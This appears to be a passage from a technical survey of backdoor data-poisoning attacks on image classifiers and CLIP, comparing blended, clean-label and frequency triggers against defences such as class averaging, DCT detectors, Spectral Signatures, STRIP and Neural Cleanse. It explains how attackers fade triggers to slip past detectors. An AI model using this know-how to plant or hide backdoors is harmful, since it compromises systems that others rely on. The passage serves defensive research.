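Except on Tiny-ImageNet, Narcissus's poisoned images are closer to their originals than those with the blended trigger. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus changes pixel values by about 16 levels on average and the blend by about 19. But the attacker triples the pattern's strength to make the triggered images, which raises the average change to about 45 levels. This is the same pixel error as the cartoon at an opacity of about 0.4, which anyone who looked at the picture would notice.

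The comparison slightly favors Narcissus, because the blended attack in the table uses an opacity of 0.2 but also works at lower opacities. The Narcissus training images have about the same pixel error as images blended with the cartoon at an opacity of 0.14. Lin and colleagues trained with the cartoon at 0.1 and wrong labels, and their attack succeeded on 99.80% of images at a test opacity of 0.2. An attacker who can count on nobody checking labels can therefore use fainter changes with the older blending method than with Narcissus, in both training and testing.

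Keeping the true label does not always require a conspicuous change, however. COMBAT succeeded on 83.20% of images with changes of at most 4 levels, though it probably needed to poison half of the target class. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, the poisoned pictures that viewers could not pick out also had true labels. That attack leaves a reviewer of the training data almost nothing to find, but it requires the victim to train on generated pictures that the attacker supplies.

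When an attacker puts an ordinary overlay on ordinary photographs and keeps their true labels, the remaining clue is the overlay. The attacker may have to add it to a large part of one class. If half the lorries carry the same faint stripes, a reviewer who scrolls through the lorry folder has 2,500 chances to notice them.

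## What simple automated checks miss and catch

A program can check every training picture, which a reviewer rarely has time to do. The simplest checks use only the pictures, their labels and some arithmetic, without a classifier trained on the data. Blended images easily pass checks for odd individual pictures or odd totals, but they are more likely to fail checks for a pattern shared by many pictures or an unusual amount of fine detail.

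### Counting the labels

The standard attack gives all poisoned images the same label, so that label gains images. Chen and colleagues considered counting the images under each label, but concluded that this would not work because their clean data was already very uneven. If a person has 470 images, the average in that dataset, and the attacker adds 115, the new total of 585 would not look suspicious.

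This argument holds only if the defender doesn't know how many pictures each label should have. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training pictures per class. If an attacker relabels 150 pictures from the other classes, the target label has 5,150 and the others have about 4,983 each, so a defender can detect the attack by counting. ImageNet's classes are uneven, but none has more than 1,300 training pictures. An attacker who relabelled 1,280 would give the target label up to twice as many as any other class. A company that takes 50 photographs of each employee for its door lock could also find extra pictures by counting.

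A count fails against clean-label attacks. It also fails if the attacker can delete a genuine picture for every poisoned one they add.

### Distance from the average picture

Chen and colleagues also tested a common method for finding outliers. They averaged the whole training set into one picture, measured how far each training picture was from it, and removed the farthest 5%. This discarded about 30,000 of around 600,000 photographs, but none of the poisoned images.

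They ran this test on two attacks, one with a single photograph as the trigger and one with faintly blended glasses. Neither result is surprising. The copies of the single photograph are nearly identical, so they are all about equally far from the average, and a randomly chosen photograph has a 95% chance of surviving the cut. The glasses change only part of the face, and the blend moves those pixels only a fifth of the way from the face to the glasses.

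Full-image overlays were not part of the test, but they should pass even more easily. If $m$ is the average picture, a blended image differs from it by

$$x' - m = (1-\alpha)(x - m) + \alpha(k - m)$$

The blend shrinks the photograph's own deviation and adds a small share of the pattern's. With the typical spreads of 63 levels for photographs and 74 for the noise pattern, an opacity of 0.2 gives

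$$\sqrt{(0.8 \times 63)^2 + (0.2 \times 74)^2} \approx 53$$

The typical deviation per pixel value therefore falls from 63 levels to about 53. Across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the distance from the average falls from about 3,500 to 2,900, so the overlay makes the picture more ordinary by this measure.

Under the same assumptions, a blended image is closer to the average than its original whenever

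$$\alpha < \frac{2\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_k$ are the two spreads. For noise, the limit is an opacity of 0.84. Even for a pattern that is half black and half white, it is 0.39, well above the training opacities in the published attacks on whole images.

Removing the pictures closest to the average wouldn't work either. Photographs taken in fog or flat light are also close to the average, and contrast varies much more between ordinary pictures than the blend changes it.

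Measuring each picture's distance from the average for its label could work better on faces, because poisoned images of strangers might stand out from the genuine frames. This check would detect the mislabeled faces and would work equally well without any overlay. It would be much weaker on CIFAR-10, where pictures in the same class already differ greatly.

### Hashes and duplicate searches

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel value produces a different code, so a defender with a trusted list of codes can detect any later change to the pictures. This check would detect images replaced by someone who bought an expired web domain, as long as the dataset's makers had published the codes along with the image addresses. It would also flag harmless changes, such as a website saving its pictures again at lower quality. It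 can't detect an insider's attack that adds new pictures, because there are no earlier codes to compare them with.

A perceptual hash, or pHash, is meant to stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, so that a program can find copies of it. A common version shrinks the picture to a small grey copy, measures 64 broad variations in brightness, and records whether each is above or below the middle value. Tajalli and colleagues used pHash as another score of how much a trigger changes an image. A score of 100 means the altered image has the same hash as the original.

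| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 89.8 | 89.0 | 89.44 | 89.9 |
| Patch | 95.2 | 94.1 | 91.79 | 97.2 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 96.1 | 95.2 | 97.35 | 98.0 |
| Narcissus, triggered images | 82.2 | 84.6 | 70.98 | 82.8 |

If the score is the percentage of matching bits in a 64-bit hash, a blended image differs from its original in six or seven bits, whereas two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. A duplicate search would therefore probably match the blended image to its original, but only if the original was also available. Tajalli and colleagues point out that their image scores require both the clean picture and the trigger, and are not detection methods for a defender who has neither.

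A duplicate search can still catch a careless attacker. If someone copies pictures from the training set, blends in the pattern, and adds the copies under a new label, the search will find pairs of near-identical pictures with different labels. It might even have worked in the 2017 tests if neighbouring frames of one video ended up in both the training set and the attacker's supply, since a poisoned frame could then match a clean one of the same face under another name. An attacker who uses their own photographs avoids creating these matches.

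Comparing the hashes of poisoned images with each other is unlikely to reveal the shared overlay, because at an opacity of 0.2 each hash mostly reflects the underlying photograph, and the photographs are all different. A random-noise overlay affects the hash even less than a cartoon does, because shrinking the picture averages most of the noise away.

### Averaging the pictures under each label

A defender can look for the repeated pattern by averaging all the pictures under one label. The scenes blur together while the shared pattern remains, as in the first step of training, but the defender doesn't have to train a model.

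If a share $q$ of the pictures under a label carries the pattern, blending changes their average by

$$q\,\alpha\,(k - m)$$

For CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisoned images, a third of the 7,500 images under the target label carry the pattern. When all 7,500 are averaged, a noise pattern blended at an opacity of 0.2 keeps a spread of $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.2 \times 74 \approx 4.9$ levels, while the random variation from the photographs falls to only $63/\sqrt{7500} \approx 0.7$ levels.

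The table repeats the calculation for other attacks, with the noise pattern at 0.2 throughout. The results are our own estimates, not published test results, and assume that every dataset has the same spread as CIFAR-10 and that the pictures are independent.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoned share of the target label | Pattern left in the average, in levels | Random variation, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
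| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 33% | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 9% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 3% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | 1,280 | 50% | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| YouTube Faces | 115 | 20% | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The average of thousands of unrelated photographs is normally a smooth blur. A speckle of 4.9 levels would be obvious on it once someone increased the contrast, and a cartoon would show up as an outline. At two seconds each, a reviewer could look at the averages for all 1,283 people in the Berkeley collection in about 43 minutes. Looking through the photographs themselves would take more than eight working weeks.

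The same method can expose clean-label attacks that use a fixed overlay, even though every label is correct. If half the pictures in a class carry the SIG stripes at a strength of 20 levels, the class average has stripes at a strength of 10 levels.

Attacks that poison fewer images are harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the noise pattern at 0.2 opacity is weaker than the random variation when fewer than about 310 images are poisoned. An attacker may need fewer than that, since 250 images with the cartoon at the same opacity were enough in the BackdoorBench tests.

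A program could probably detect weaker patterns than a person can see in the averages. With 150 poisoned images, the pattern would increase the variance of the average by about a quarter. That increase should be measurable over 3,072 pixel values if the other labels show how much variation to expect. Real photographs make the task easier than the table suggests, at least for noise patterns, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Most of the random variation in the average is therefore smooth, and subtracting a blurred copy would remove much of it while keeping the pattern's speckle.

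Averaging works less well when the clean pictures share details. Traffic signs and aligned faces, for example, leave real edges in the average. When a person's frames come from only two videos, the average may look almost like a portrait, and the table's estimate of random variation is much too low. A photographer's watermark could also cause a false alarm. If the pictures have different sizes, the defender must first resize them, which can blur or misalign a fine pattern.

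The method can also fail if the trigger changes from picture to picture. Yue, Lv and colleagues, in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* (2023), treat a picture as a sum of wave patterns and set a few of these waves to fixed strengths, slightly above their average in the target class. Each picture needs a different change to reach those strengths. The researchers chose waves that vary a lot between pictures, so the changes largely cancel out in the average. The attack, which keeps the true labels, succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images.

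However, fixing the strength of the chosen waves should leave another clue, because their strength would vary unusually little among the poisoned images. A defender who measured this variation within each label might notice.

### What a blend does to a picture's frequencies

Frequency analysis also treats a picture as a sum of waves, but it can examine one picture at a time. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, measures how strongly each wave is present. For one colour channel of a picture $N$ pixels square, it computes

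$$F(u,v) = c(u)\,c(v)\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x_{i,j}\cos\left[\frac{\pi u}{N}\left(i+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi v}{N}\left(j+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is a pixel value, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of half-waves down and across the picture. The factors $c(u)$ and $c(v)$ only set the scale. When $u$ and $v$ are both zero, the result represents overall brightness. Low values of $u$ and $v$ describe broad changes, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high values describe fine texture and sharp edges. A 32-by-32-pixel channel gives 1,024 numbers, which contain the same information as its pixels.

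According to *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, the average strength of the waves that make up an ordinary photograph falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of their frequency. An overlay with a lot of fine detail can therefore stand out in the high frequencies even when it changes each pixel only slightly.

The transform consists only of sums, so a blended picture has blended frequencies:

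$$F_{x'} = (1-\alpha)F_x + \alpha F_k$$

Random noise is about equally strong at all frequencies. At an opacity of 0.2, it adds a random amount, with a spread of about 15 levels, to every frequency, including the highest ones, which are usually weak in a photograph. The cartoon adds high frequencies mainly through its sharp outlines.

This suggests that noise should be easier to detect than a cartoon by frequency analysis, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues observed by eye. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* did not test the 2017 noise overlay, but its detector caught 99.99% of CIFAR-10 images containing a different, computed perturbation that consists mostly of high frequencies.

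They give another reason why blends contain fine detail, namely that mixing two unrelated pictures can increase the differences between neighbouring pixels. This is doubtful for a true weighted average. If the overlay is a photograph with the same typical spectrum as the original, the average power at every frequency changes by a factor of

$$(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2$$

which is 0.68 at an opacity of 0.2. The fine waves become weaker, in the same proportion as the broad ones. The cartoon's outlines are a more likely cause of the extra detail, so a detector that works on the cartoon may do worse if the overlay is an ordinary photograph.

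### How many blended images a frequency detector finds

The same researchers trained a detector without showing it any of the triggers they tested it on. They altered copies of clean pictures and trained a small network to distinguish the copies from the originals by their DCT values. They altered the copies by adding white or coloured rectangles, random noise or shadows, or by faintly blending in another picture from the same dataset. The network had six convolutional layers for small pictures, but a single weighted sum of the DCT values was enough for photographs 224 pixels wide.

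They then tested the detector on equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, with the Hello Kitty cartoon as the blended trigger. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, GTSRB and PubFig (a collection of photographs of public figures). It also shows the results for a detector that used pixel values instead of frequencies. We used the reported accuracies to calculate the shares of clean pictures that were flagged.

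| Dataset | Blended images found, frequencies | Clean images flagged, frequencies | Blended images found, pixels | Clean images flagged, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.30% | 2.3% | 30.90% | 1.9% |
| GTSRB | 99.43% | 12.1% | 69.91% | 8.7% |
| PubFig | 100% | 1.4% | 91.80% | 67.3% |

The frequency detector is clearly better than the pixel detector. On PubFig, the pixel detector found most blended images only because it also flagged two thirds of the clean ones.

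The test was easier for blends than for some other triggers because the detector had trained on blends with other pictures. The cartoon's opacity also isn't reported, so the results don't show how well the detector would work on the faintest attacks. Lowering the opacity from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces the power the pattern adds to each wave by a factor of 100.

Even a detection rate of 96.30% may leave enough poisoned images in a training set for a backdoor to work. If CIFAR-10 contained 2,500 poisoned images, about 92 would remain after the defender deleted everything the detector flagged. In the BackdoorBench tests, 50 poisoned images were enough for the backdoor to work more than half the time. If the set had contained only 150, about six would remain, probably too few for a reliable backdoor. The defender would also delete about 1,100 clean images, a small loss from a set of 50,000.

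The detector can also check pictures sent to the finished model. If an attacker uses a stronger overlay at this stage to make the backdoor more reliable, the overlay is probably easier to detect. But false alarms matter more here, because a system that rejected 12.1% of ordinary traffic signs would be of little use in a car.

A simple detector based on a weighted sum became more accurate as the researchers enlarged the PubFig pictures from 32 to 224 pixels, and it gave satisfactory results above about 160. Larger pictures have more high-frequency values that can reveal a trigger, although the extra pixels may also help a network learn a fainter overlay.

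### Using the detector on other pictures

The good results depend on the defender having clean pictures similar to the ones being checked. On German traffic signs, the CIFAR-10 detector found 96.18% of the blended images but also flagged about 63% of the clean ones. Adjusting it with 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced false alarms to about 17%, but also reduced the detection rate for blended images to 45.67%. Detection rates for the other triggers stayed above 95%.

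They attribute the drop to differences between the two datasets. The adjusted detectors did better on a set of Chinese traffic signs. One first trained on German signs found 98.92% of the blended images, and one first trained on CIFAR-10 found 92.01%. However, their accuracies imply that they also flagged about 33% and 25% of the clean signs, respectively. The high detection rates therefore don't mean that a company could rely on a downloaded detector.

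### Triggers that avoid the high frequencies

An attacker can respond by leaving out the fine detail. The researchers first used blurred random patches and photographs as triggers. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded on 75.54% of triggered images on average, and clean accuracy fell from 85.50% without poisoning to 76.29%. They then used a classifier trained on clean data to compute a smooth pattern that pushed pictures towards one class. With 10% of the training data poisoned, this pattern succeeded on 97.25% of images, and clean accuracy was 84.54%.

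On GTSRB, the smooth trigger succeeded on 97.86% of images. The original frequency detector found only 55.31% of them, and the attack still had a success rate of 40.97% after the flagged images were rejected. After further training on images with this trigger, the detector found 85.53%, and the success rate fell to 13.27%.

How well the detector recognises new patterns depends on which smooth triggers it trains on. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on simple blurred patterns recognised the pattern it had seen but missed others. One trained on the computed smooth trigger detected an average of 89.37% of images with blurred patterns that were new to it. The researchers suggest that the computed trigger is a better training example because it is harder for the detector to distinguish from clean images.

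Smooth triggers have drawbacks for the attacker, because the effective version requires a suitable classifier trained on clean data and may be easier for people to see. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) apparently calls these triggers "smooth but visible". Its own attack changes the frequencies to which a model is most sensitive, and its two proposed defences alter the frequencies of incoming pictures instead of identifying the poisoned ones.

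Later attackers tried to limit the change in both the pixels and the frequencies. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) warns that carelessly chosen frequency triggers leave recognisable traces. Its attack searches for suitable waves and penalises large changes. A single penalty covers both pixels and frequencies because the DCT preserves the total squared difference between two pictures. But such a penalty restricts only the size of the change, so a small change could still stand out if it were concentrated in a wave that is normally close to zero.

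Wang and colleagues kept the higher frequencies in their two-wave colour trigger, and report that existing anomaly-detection methods did not find the attack. Averaging each frequency's strength across all the pictures under a label might work better. Wang and colleagues strengthened each wave by 30 on CIFAR-10. By our own estimate, if a third of the pictures under the target label carried the trigger, the average strength of each wave would rise by 10, while averaging 7,500 pictures would shrink the ordinary random variation by a factor of about 87. A trigger that is hard to find in one picture could therefore be conspicuous across a whole class.

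## What the trained model gives away

However faint the overlay is, it has to change the network's calculation enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Let $\phi(x)$ again be the list of features from which the last layer scores each class. Suppose the overlay shifts a frog's features by $d$. The model then labels the picture a lorry only if

$$(w_t - w_c)\cdot d > s_c(x) - s_t(x)$$

where $w_t$ and $w_c$ are the last layer's weights for the target label (lorry) and the true class (frog), and $s_t(x)$ and $s_c(x)$ are their scores for the photograph without the overlay. The right-hand side is the frog's lead, and it does not depend on the opacity. A network that responds to an overlay at 0.05 therefore needs about as large a shift in its features as one that responds only at 0.5. Its earlier layers just have to amplify the pattern more.

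The shift also tends to point the same way in every picture. Poisoned pictures of frogs, ships and horses share only the overlay, so the easiest solution for the network is a single response that pushes them all towards the target label. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* estimates this direction by averaging the features of pictures with the trigger and subtracting the average for the same pictures without it. In a CIFAR-10 model with a patch trigger, moving the features of clean pictures in this direction, without adding the patch, raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance between the two averages, and to almost 100% at the full distance.

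### Measuring the footprint

In their October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues rate each family of attacks by its footprint in the image, the features and the weights. Patch and blended triggers, which they treat as one family, get "low–mixed" for the image and "high" for both features and weights. Taken separately, the measurements for the blended trigger support the feature rating better than the weight rating.

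Two of the measures concern features. The silhouette score treats clean and poisoned pictures as two groups. For each picture, it compares the average distance to its own group, $a$, with the average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average is close to 1 when two groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap. The second measure, the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance (DSWD), is how far the features of clean pictures would have to move along the directions the network uses to tell classes apart to match those of triggered pictures.

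The other three measures concern channels, which are the outputs of individual filters. UCLC is an upper limit, calculated from the weights, on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. TAC is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger appears. TUP is a channel's TAC divided by the same channel's TAC in a clean network, then multiplied by its UCLC. The table gives the highest value across channels for UCLC and TAC, and the average across channels for TUP. All results are for ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate, and higher numbers mean a larger footprint.

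| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, blended | 0.473 | 0.435 | 0.339 | 0.022 |
| Silhouette, patch | 0.507 | 0.511 | 0.295 | 0.588 |
| DSWD, blended | 2.05 | 1.27 | 1.339 | 1.60 |
| DSWD, patch | 2.01 | 1.27 | 1.067 | 1.78 |
| UCLC, no backdoor | 6.09 | 4.92 | 4.19 | 5.31 |
| UCLC, blended | 6.49 | 4.73 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| TAC, blended | 3.05 | 6.46 | 23.87 | 6.24 |
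| TAC, patch | 3.90 | 7.32 | 21.34 | 15.3 |
| TUP, blended | 3.68 | 10.2 | 3.885 | 3.30 |
| TUP, patch | 16.2 | 27.7 | 10.227 | 18.4 |

On three of the four datasets, the poisoned images form a fairly distinct group. On Imagenette they barely form one, although the attack succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images. DSWD still shows a clear shift there, so the result depends on the measure used. The silhouette score is also calculated from a two-dimensional map of the features, which distorts distances. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger had a silhouette score of 0.524 on VGG16 and 0.433 on ViT-Small, so the grouping is not limited to ResNet-18.

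With a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the silhouette score for poisoned CIFAR-10 training images fell from 0.473 to 0.276, while DSWD, which is measured on triggered test images, stayed about the same at 2.08. A small attack therefore seems to leave a less distinct group in the training data, even though the trigger shifts the trained model's features about as far.

The weights reveal much less. UCLC differs by less than 9% between blended and clean models, which is smaller than the roughly 17% change that typically comes from retraining the same attack with new random seeds. TUP is 2.6 to 5.6 times higher for the patch than for the overlay. This is probably because an overlay across the whole picture also disturbs a clean network, which lowers the ratio, while a small corner patch hardly disturbs it.

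Tajalli and colleagues also rank every attack against the others on the same dataset, from 0 for the smallest footprint to 1 for the largest. The blended trigger averages 0.59 for features and 0.45 for weights, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the patch. The patch therefore contributes more than the blended trigger to the "high" rating for weights. For the image, the blended trigger averages 0.62 and the patch 0.37.

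Across all 76 attack settings in the study, the image measures had an average rank correlation of −0.11 with the feature measures and −0.24 with the weight measures, and both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The size of the change to an image is therefore a poor predictor of how large a trace the attack leaves in the model, but the results don't show that smaller changes reliably leave larger traces.

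Some variants try to give poisoned images features similar to those of clean images, but they are less dependable, with success rates that vary more than the ordinary blend's. Across four datasets and two poisoning rates, Adap-Blend succeeded on 53.9% to 96.36% of triggered images and Adap-Patch on 0.26% to 92.2%. A failed backdoor also leaves little trace in the features, so a faint trace is evidence of a stealthy attack only if the attack also succeeds.

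Most of these measures, like the image scores, require information that a defender doesn't have. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone, and it barely distinguishes a model with a blended backdoor from a clean one, so defenders have to look for the backdoor's effects instead.

### Sorting the training pictures

Activation Clustering takes the images under each label, reduces their features to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups. If the groups are clearly separate, one of them may be poisoned. The method relies on poisoned images differing from genuine ones more than natural subgroups of a class, such as lorries seen from the front and lorries seen from the side, differ from each other.

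Spectral Signatures finds the direction $v$ in which the features under a label vary most. It then gives each picture the score

$$\tau_i = \left((\phi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\right)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the features under that label, and removes the pictures with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned images are numerous enough, and shifted far enough, to account for much of the variation. Both methods need the training data and a network already trained on it, but not the trigger.

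Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the overlay is easier to learn than the ordinary classes, so it flags the pictures whose loss falls fastest early in training. It later makes the network unlearn those pictures.

Lin and colleagues tested all three methods on CIFAR-10. They first used a blended trigger at an opacity of 0.3 in both training and testing, and the attack succeeded on 99.89% of images. They then made the training trigger fainter and chose a test opacity that kept the success rate high. Recall is the share of poisoned images that a method finds.

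| Detector | Result with training at 0.3 | Change with the fainter trigger | Fainter attack, training and test opacity | Success of the fainter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering (silhouette) | 0.61 | −0.47 | 0.07 and 0.3 | 98.95% |
| Spectral Signatures (recall) | 88.00% | −34.32 points | 0.07 and 0.1 | 94.14% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (recall) | 95.04% | −94.76 points | 0.05 and 0.2 | 94.12% |

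The remaining 53.68% recall of Spectral Signatures is little better than chance if Lin and colleagues used the method's original setting, which removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender expects to be poisoned. With 2,500 poisoned images, that would mean removing 3,750 of the roughly 7,500 images under the target label. Removing the same number at random would catch about 50% of the poisoned ones.

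### Why a weak training signal defeats them

A strong overlay lets the network separate all the poisoned images early, with one response that moves them well past the class boundary. A faint overlay is harder to separate from the photograph, so the response varies more from picture to picture. In the opacity grid, the models trained at 0.05 and 0.07 missed the overlay in many new pictures, even at the opacity used in training.

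The network still has to fit the poisoned training images that the overlay alone doesn't move far enough. It probably memorises many of them individually, using details of each photograph unrelated to the trigger. This takes longer, so their loss no longer falls first. It also spreads their features out, because the network needs a shared shift only where it relies on the overlay. When the attacker later raises the opacity, the network's weak response to the overlay becomes strong enough to work on almost any picture. This explanation fits the results, but Lin and colleagues did not test it directly.

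A defender therefore can't take a clean result from these methods as evidence that the data is clean. A partial success can also mislead. If Spectral Signatures detects 53.68% of 2,500 poisoned images, about 1,160 remain, or more than 2% of the dataset. Lin and colleagues warn that incomplete cleaning may lead to a weaker backdoor that is harder to detect later.

The methods fail here partly because they depend on how the network learns. Averaging the pictures under each label, as described in the previous section, doesn't depend on this, although a fainter overlay also leaves a fainter trace in the average.

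### Altering pictures as they arrive

Other detectors examine the pictures submitted to the finished model. STRIP mixes each incoming picture with several clean ones and measures how uncertain the model becomes, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. An ordinary frog mixed with a ship, a horse and a car should produce varied and uncertain answers. A triggered frog may keep getting the target label whatever the other picture shows, so its entropy stays low. The method assumes that the trigger survives the mixing. Averaging two pictures equally would halve the overlay's opacity, and a model trained on a strong overlay might then stop responding, so the way the pictures are mixed matters.

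Scale-Up multiplies an image's pixel values by two, three or more, caps them at the maximum, and checks whether the predicted label changes. Ordinary predictions tend to change as the image becomes washed out, while predictions caused by a trigger tend to stay the same. The check needs only the model's predicted labels, not its weights.

Lin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with the blended trigger at an opacity of 0.3 and tested both detectors on equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures. At a test opacity of 0.25, the attack succeeded on 95.46% of images, and both detectors had an AUC of 0.84. Each detector therefore rated a randomly chosen triggered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores of both kinds of picture follow bell curves of equal width, a detector set to reject 5% of clean pictures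 would catch about 41% of triggered ones.

An attacker can make triggered images harder to detect by weakening the trigger at test time. Lowering a patch's test opacity from 1 to 0.7 reduced STRIP's AUC from 0.99 to 0.80 and Scale-Up's from 0.96 to 0.62, while the attack still succeeded on 91.62% of images.

An attacker who wants to avoid the training-data detectors would use a stronger trigger in testing than in training. The experiments with STRIP and Scale-Up used models trained on the strongest trigger, so they don't show how well these detectors work against this attack.

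### Rebuilding the trigger

A defender can also search for the trigger in the model itself. For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that together turn clean pictures into that label:

$$\min_{m,p}\; \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta\left((1-m)\otimes x + m\otimes p\right),\, t\right) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is averaged over clean pictures, and the last term penalises the sum of the mask's values with weight $\lambda$. If the mask for one label is much smaller than the rest, the method flags that label as the target of a backdoor.

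The formula can represent a blended trigger exactly, with $p$ as the overlay and every value of $m$ equal to its opacity. But the penalty grows with the sum of the mask, which is much larger for an overlay than for a small patch. An opaque patch of 3 by 3 pixels has a mask sum of 9, while an overlay at 0.2 opacity has a sum of about 205 on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 10,000 on a picture 224 pixels square. The search therefore favours a few strongly altered pixels over the real trigger, and the target label may not stand out if other labels need masks of similar size.

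In tests limited to patches, Lin and colleagues found that fainter training triggers are easier to rebuild. FeatureRE, another reconstruction method, flagged the model trained with a patch blended at 0.4 but missed the one trained with an opaque patch. Lin and colleagues suggest that a backdoor trained on a strong trigger responds to a narrower range of patterns, which makes it harder to find.

However, FeatureRE also flagged a model trained at 0.2, where the attack succeeded on only 9.75% of images, about the rate expected by chance. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is sensitive, but it could also be a false alarm. If the main result holds for overlays, an attacker who fades the trigger to hide it from training-data checks makes it easier to find in the finished model.

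*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers that cover the whole image. It examines CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. In the paper's scenario, an outside company adapts CLIP for a customer by training a small extra network that adjusts those descriptions to each picture, and plants the backdoor in that network.

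For each candidate class $c$, the method searches for one overlay $\delta$ that makes unrelated pictures look like that class:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left[l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\right], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here $l_c$ is the score for class $c$, and $D$ is a set of 1,000 unlabelled pictures that show none of the candidate classes. The limit lets the search change every pixel value by up to 4 levels, with no penalty for changing many pixels. The method flags the model if the overlay for one class works unusually well and is unusually easy to find.

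Jindal and colleagues correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean, across ten datasets and four attacks that included the blended trigger. Their method had an AUC of 0.973, while an adapted version of Neural Cleanse had 0.495, which is no better than guessing. The AUC is more informative than the 94% accuracy because the design suggests that each dataset had four backdoored models and one clean one, in which case flagging every model would be right 80% of the time.

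The search may not recover the attacker's picture, because a blend at an opacity of 0.2 can change pixel values by up to 51 levels, far more than the search allows. The overlay it finds may instead be a different pattern that produces the same classification.

### Other inputs that activate the backdoor

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, published in March 2026, examines such patterns, which it calls alternative triggers. The researchers searched for a small change to each picture that would both produce the target label and move the features along the backdoor direction, raising

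$$J(x) = -\text{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \phi(x), d_\ell\rangle$$

where CE is the usual training loss for the target label $y_t$, $d_\ell$ is the backdoor direction and $\beta$ controls how much the direction matters. No pixel value could change by more than 32 levels. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, these changes succeeded on 99.53% of pictures when the model had a blended backdoor, compared with 83.98% for the original overlay.

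They then retrained backdoored models on correctly labeled pictures carrying the original trigger. This reduced the success of fixed original triggers, including the blend, almost to chance, but the alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Retraining on the alternative triggers instead did not solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, these triggers still succeeded on more than 95% of pictures for the blended model.

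The argument that all these inputs use the same backdoor is weaker than the success rates suggest, because networks without a backdoor are also vulnerable to small changes computed to produce a chosen label. Even without the term for the backdoor direction, a standard search limited to 8 levels succeeded on 96.99% of pictures in the blended CIFAR-10 model. The original triggers failed on clean networks in the main experiments, but running the same search on clean networks would show how much of its success is due to the backdoor.

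The alternative triggers are also much less convenient for an attacker, who needs the model's weights to compute a new change for each picture, while the original overlay is a single picture that works without access to the model. Even so, a known trigger's low success rate after a repair is not enough to show that the model is safe.

### Repairing the model

Recent repairs do well when tested only with the original trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains the suspect model so that its intermediate layers focus on the same parts of a picture as those of a clean "teacher" network. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, because backdoor neurons tend to push the answer towards the target label when disturbed. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports the ranges in the table across attack types that include the blended trigger.

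| Repair | Success of the original trigger afterwards | Success of alternative triggers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |
| BAN, on CIFAR-10 | 8–21% | 74–87% |

The overlays that Jindal and colleagues rebuild can also be used to repair the model. They added each overlay to correctly labelled pictures and retrained the model on the results for a couple of steps. Attack success fell below 10%, and clean accuracy changed by no more than about 1 percentage point. The defender needed the model's weights and some correctly labelled pictures, but not the original trigger or any poisoned images.
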